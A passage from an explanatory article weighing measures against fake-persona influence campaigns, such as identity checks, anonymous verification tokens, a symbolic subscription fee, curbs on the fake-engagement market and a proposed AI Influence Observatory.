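Identity checks would do more to limit the number of fake personas. If every account required a passport, an operator would need 100 passports to run 100 personas. However, millions of internet users have no official identification, and dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if anyone can connect their names to their posts. A leaked list of names could do more harm to a Chinese exile whose family still lives in China than harassment by fake accounts.

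Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour letting people post anonymously after verification. An outside body could confirm that someone is a real person and give them a digital token, which the platform accepts without learning their name. A well-designed system can prevent even the outside body from linking the token to the account. People could still sell their tokens or rent out their accounts, and Storm-1516 already relies on real influencers.

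Another suggested measure is a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a month, 100 personas would cost an operator $1,200 a year, and 25,000 accounts would cost $300,000. The fee would therefore deter crude mass campaigns much more than a small, patient swarm. It would also exclude some of the poorest users.

Another proposal is to disrupt the market in which private firms sell fake likes, followers and whole campaigns. Platforms could refuse to pay for views that come from bots and publish audited figures on how much of their traffic is fake. They have little reason to do so voluntarily, since fake accounts can inflate the figures they show to advertisers. This approach burdens ordinary users less than identity checks do, and it targets distribution, which is harder for operators to obtain than text.

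Finally, Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports on incidents. Such reports could have helped in Romania, where judges annulled an election on the basis of intelligence that outsiders couldn't check. But verification takes time, and a fake like the Talarico video can spread widely within a day.

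An observatory would also need protection from the politicians it might embarrass. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online manipulation, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation by Republicans, who accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. Stanford, which denied this, had spent millions of dollars on legal fees defending the group.
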